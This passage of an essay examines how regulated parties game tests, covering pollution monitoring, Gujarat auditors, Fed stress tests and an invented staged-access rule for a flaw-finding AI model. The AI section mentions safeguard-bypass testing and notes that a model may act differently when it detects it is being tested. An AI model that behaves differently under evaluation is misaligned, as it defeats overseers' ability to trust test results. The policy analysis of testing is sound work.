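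Monitoring every day removes the opportunity to cut pollution only on monitored days. Zou cites EPA figures of about $41,000 a year for a site monitored daily and $21,000 for one monitored every sixth day, so the six-day schedule saves around $12 million a year across 600 sites. Monitoring on random days would cost less than daily monitoring and should also reduce gaming, because a city that doesn't know the dates has to keep its air clean every day to be sure of a good reading. The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the cost of administering a random one. Zou did not observe a random schedule, so the benefit is inferred, but the inference is fairly safe as long as nobody leaks the dates.

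### Who picks the tester

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of an alternative, involving 473 plants.

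Plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians also repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just under the limit. They reported that 7% of plants violated the standard for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

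That last result matters most for regulators. Neither the limits nor the law had changed, so plants apparently polluted less because they expected the regulator to see accurate numbers.

The trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A back-check works best on something a second technician can measure again, such as the dust from a chimney. It would have caught the false readings in Gujarat, but not a defeat device that produced the same low reading for both technicians. Random assignment would have been more useful against the cosy relationship between BRE and the insulation makers who paid it.

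### Whether to publish the test

Bank supervisors disagree about how much of a stress test to reveal. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models in full and inviting comments on both the models and each year's scenarios before using them. In February 2026 it finalized that year's scenarios after public comment. It also left banks' stress-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it could set them using models revised in response to the comments.

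The case for publishing the models is mostly about fairness. They help determine how much capital a bank must hold, and a bank that can't see them can't point out mistakes or plan for the result. American law also generally lets the public comment on binding rules before they take effect. Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve over this in December 2024.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor formerly in charge of bank supervision, opposed the proposal and warned that it would make the test easier to game. Suppose, for example, that two kinds of loan would actually lose 5% in a recession, but the published model predicts 6% for one and 4% for the other. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second cuts its projected loss by $200 million without becoming any safer. If every bank does this, they all hold the same loans, and the model's error endangers the whole system.

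Keeping the Federal Reserve's stress-test models secret has not entirely prevented gaming. According to a Financial Times report quoted by the campaign group Better Markets, Fed officials found banks holding assets that would have done very well in 2008, such as insurance against defaults on mortgage bonds. The officials concluded that the banks held them to make profits in the test. The banks didn't need to see the models to do this, because bankers could guess that a stress scenario would resemble the last crisis.

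In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear showed that whether it is better to announce a test's content depends on how strong the incentive is. Suppose an inspector has time to check 20 of a firm's 100 safety duties, and the penalty is 100 for each duty the inspector finds neglected. If the firm doesn't know which 20 the inspector will check, neglecting any one duty carries an expected penalty of 20% × 100 = 20.

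| Cost of meeting each duty | Duties met if the 20 are secret | Duties met if the inspector announces them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 |

When each duty costs 15 to meet, a firm that doesn't know which duties will be tested meets all of them. When each costs 40, the firm would rather risk the penalty, and announcing which 20 will be tested at least gets those done. Secrecy is therefore better when the share of duties tested multiplied by the penalty is greater than the cost of meeting a duty. Raising the penalty above 200 would make secrecy better even when each duty costs 40.

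A bad result can force a large bank to hold billions more in capital, which is a reason to keep some of the test's content secret. But Lazear's argument leaves out the bank's interest in correcting errors. A supervisor could partly meet that interest by publishing how its models work while keeping the scenario secret, or by publishing models after it has replaced them.

### A rule for relaxing access to an AI model

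These designs can be combined. Suppose a government restricts an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. Vetted defenders have access first, then paying customers whose identity the developer has checked, and finally the public. The developer runs the model throughout and doesn't publish its parameters. Access moves up one stage when the following invented rule is satisfied:

| Part of the rule | Requirement |
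|---|---|
| Repairs | 80% of severe flaws found at least 90 days earlier have a repair |
| Installation | 85% of a random sample of hospital and utility computers run the repaired software |
| Safeguards | None of 300 bypass attempts that are new to the developer succeeds |
| False alarms | The model refuses at most 5% of harmless security requests |
| Timing | The regulator measures once every six months, on a random day |
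| Tester | A public agency assigns the tester by lot and pays it from a levy on developers; a second team repeats a fifth of the work |
| Reversal | Access drops back one stage if confirmed attacks using the model exceed 60 a month for two months, when 40 is usual |

In the first six months, maintainers repair 1,640 of 2,000 severe flaws, or 82%, which is enough. But testers sample 1,000 computers and find the repaired software on only 790, or 79%. That is too few, so no more people get access to the model. A rule that counted only repairs would have widened access while about a fifth of the sampled computers were still open to attack.

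Six months later, 88% of sampled computers have the repairs, with a margin of error of about 2 points. All 300 bypass attempts fail, which makes it likely that fewer than 1% of bypasses of that kind would work. The model also refuses few enough harmless requests to pass, so access moves up to the second stage.

The rule makes some forms of gaming harder. It dates a flaw from its discovery, so a developer gains nothing by reporting the flaw late, provided the tester can inspect the developer's records. It also uses a random sample of computers, which is harder to influence than a list of flaws.

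Requiring several results also delays some justified relaxations. Suppose a ready society has a 90% chance of meeting each of the four measured requirements, an unready one has a 20% chance, and the results are independent. The unready society would then pass all four less than 0.2% of the time, but the ready one would pass only 66% of the time. About a third of the justified relaxations would therefore be delayed another six months, and defenders outside the vetted group would have to wait too. The results won't be independent if the same officials write all four definitions and want the same answer.

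The hidden bypass attempts become less useful once testers send them to a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can record them and train against them. Someone therefore has to write 300 new ones every six months. The tester could run the model on its own machines instead, but then a second organisation would have to protect a copy of the model from theft. Testers should also vary one feature of each request at a time, as Bernard and colleagues did with the Mercedes, because a model may respond to signs that it is being tested.

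By Lazear's reasoning, hidden tests also need a serious penalty for failure. Here, failing delays the next stage by six months, which is probably a large enough penalty for a developer that expects to earn a lot from that stage.

### Where such a rule fails

A release can be reversed only while somebody can switch the model off. The United States showed with Fable 5 in June 2026 that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn quickly. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model, so the rule can't treat publication as one more reversible stage. Publication would need a separate and stricter decision, based on what the model could do after an attacker altered it.

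If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, attackers can use that one, so keeping the first model at the second stage protects very few people. Investigators may also be unable to tell which model an attacker used. They might then blame the restricted model for attacks made with the open one and withdraw it from defenders who need it.

People can also game the reversal threshold. A developer would gain from having attacks classified as unrelated to its model, and a competitor would gain from having them classified as related. The developer holds the usage records that could show which classification is correct, so the tester needs access to those records as well.

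Rare harm is the worst case for the rule. With 40 attacks in a usual month, chance alone would rarely push the count above 60 for two months running, so the trigger gives few false alarms and responds to a large, lasting increase after about two months. Now suppose that the danger is a single catastrophe, which usually happens once in 20 years, and that wider access triples the risk:

| Time after relaxation | Chance of no catastrophe at the usual risk | Chance of no catastrophe at triple the risk |
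|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 86% |
| 5 years | 78% | 47% |
| 10 years | 61% | 22% |

After five years without a catastrophe, an official still couldn't say confidently whether the relaxation had been safe. If a catastrophe did happen, reversing the relaxation would come too late to prevent it. Near misses would give earlier warning only if they were much more common than catastrophes. Most of the protection against this kind of danger therefore has to be in place before the relaxation.

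### What the law requires so far

American state laws are much more modest than this rule. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Annual outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
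| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to the other two | From 2028 |

None of these laws creates an approval test. The developer writes its own framework, so it largely chooses its own stated criterion. The duty to report incidents comes closest to measurement in ordinary use. The reports could provide data for a reversal trigger, but developers write them themselves, and the laws don't tie them to automatic limits on access.

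When the governor signed the Illinois law in July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Whether the audits reduce gaming will depend largely on how "independent" is interpreted. In ordinary financial auditing, the company chooses and pays its auditor. A developer that did the same in Illinois would be in the position of a Gujarati plant before the trial, even if it had no other connection with the auditor. A developer with a vague framework could also easily pass an audit that checked only whether it had followed its own framework.

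Illinois could copy the Gujarat reforms by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy. But the trial covered hundreds of plants, while there are only a few frontier developers and not many outside teams able to test their models. Random assignment would keep picking the same teams, and some of them depend on developers' goodwill for access in their other work. Back-checks need far fewer teams. The state could pay one more team to repeat a random fifth of each audit, without telling the auditor in advance which fifth.
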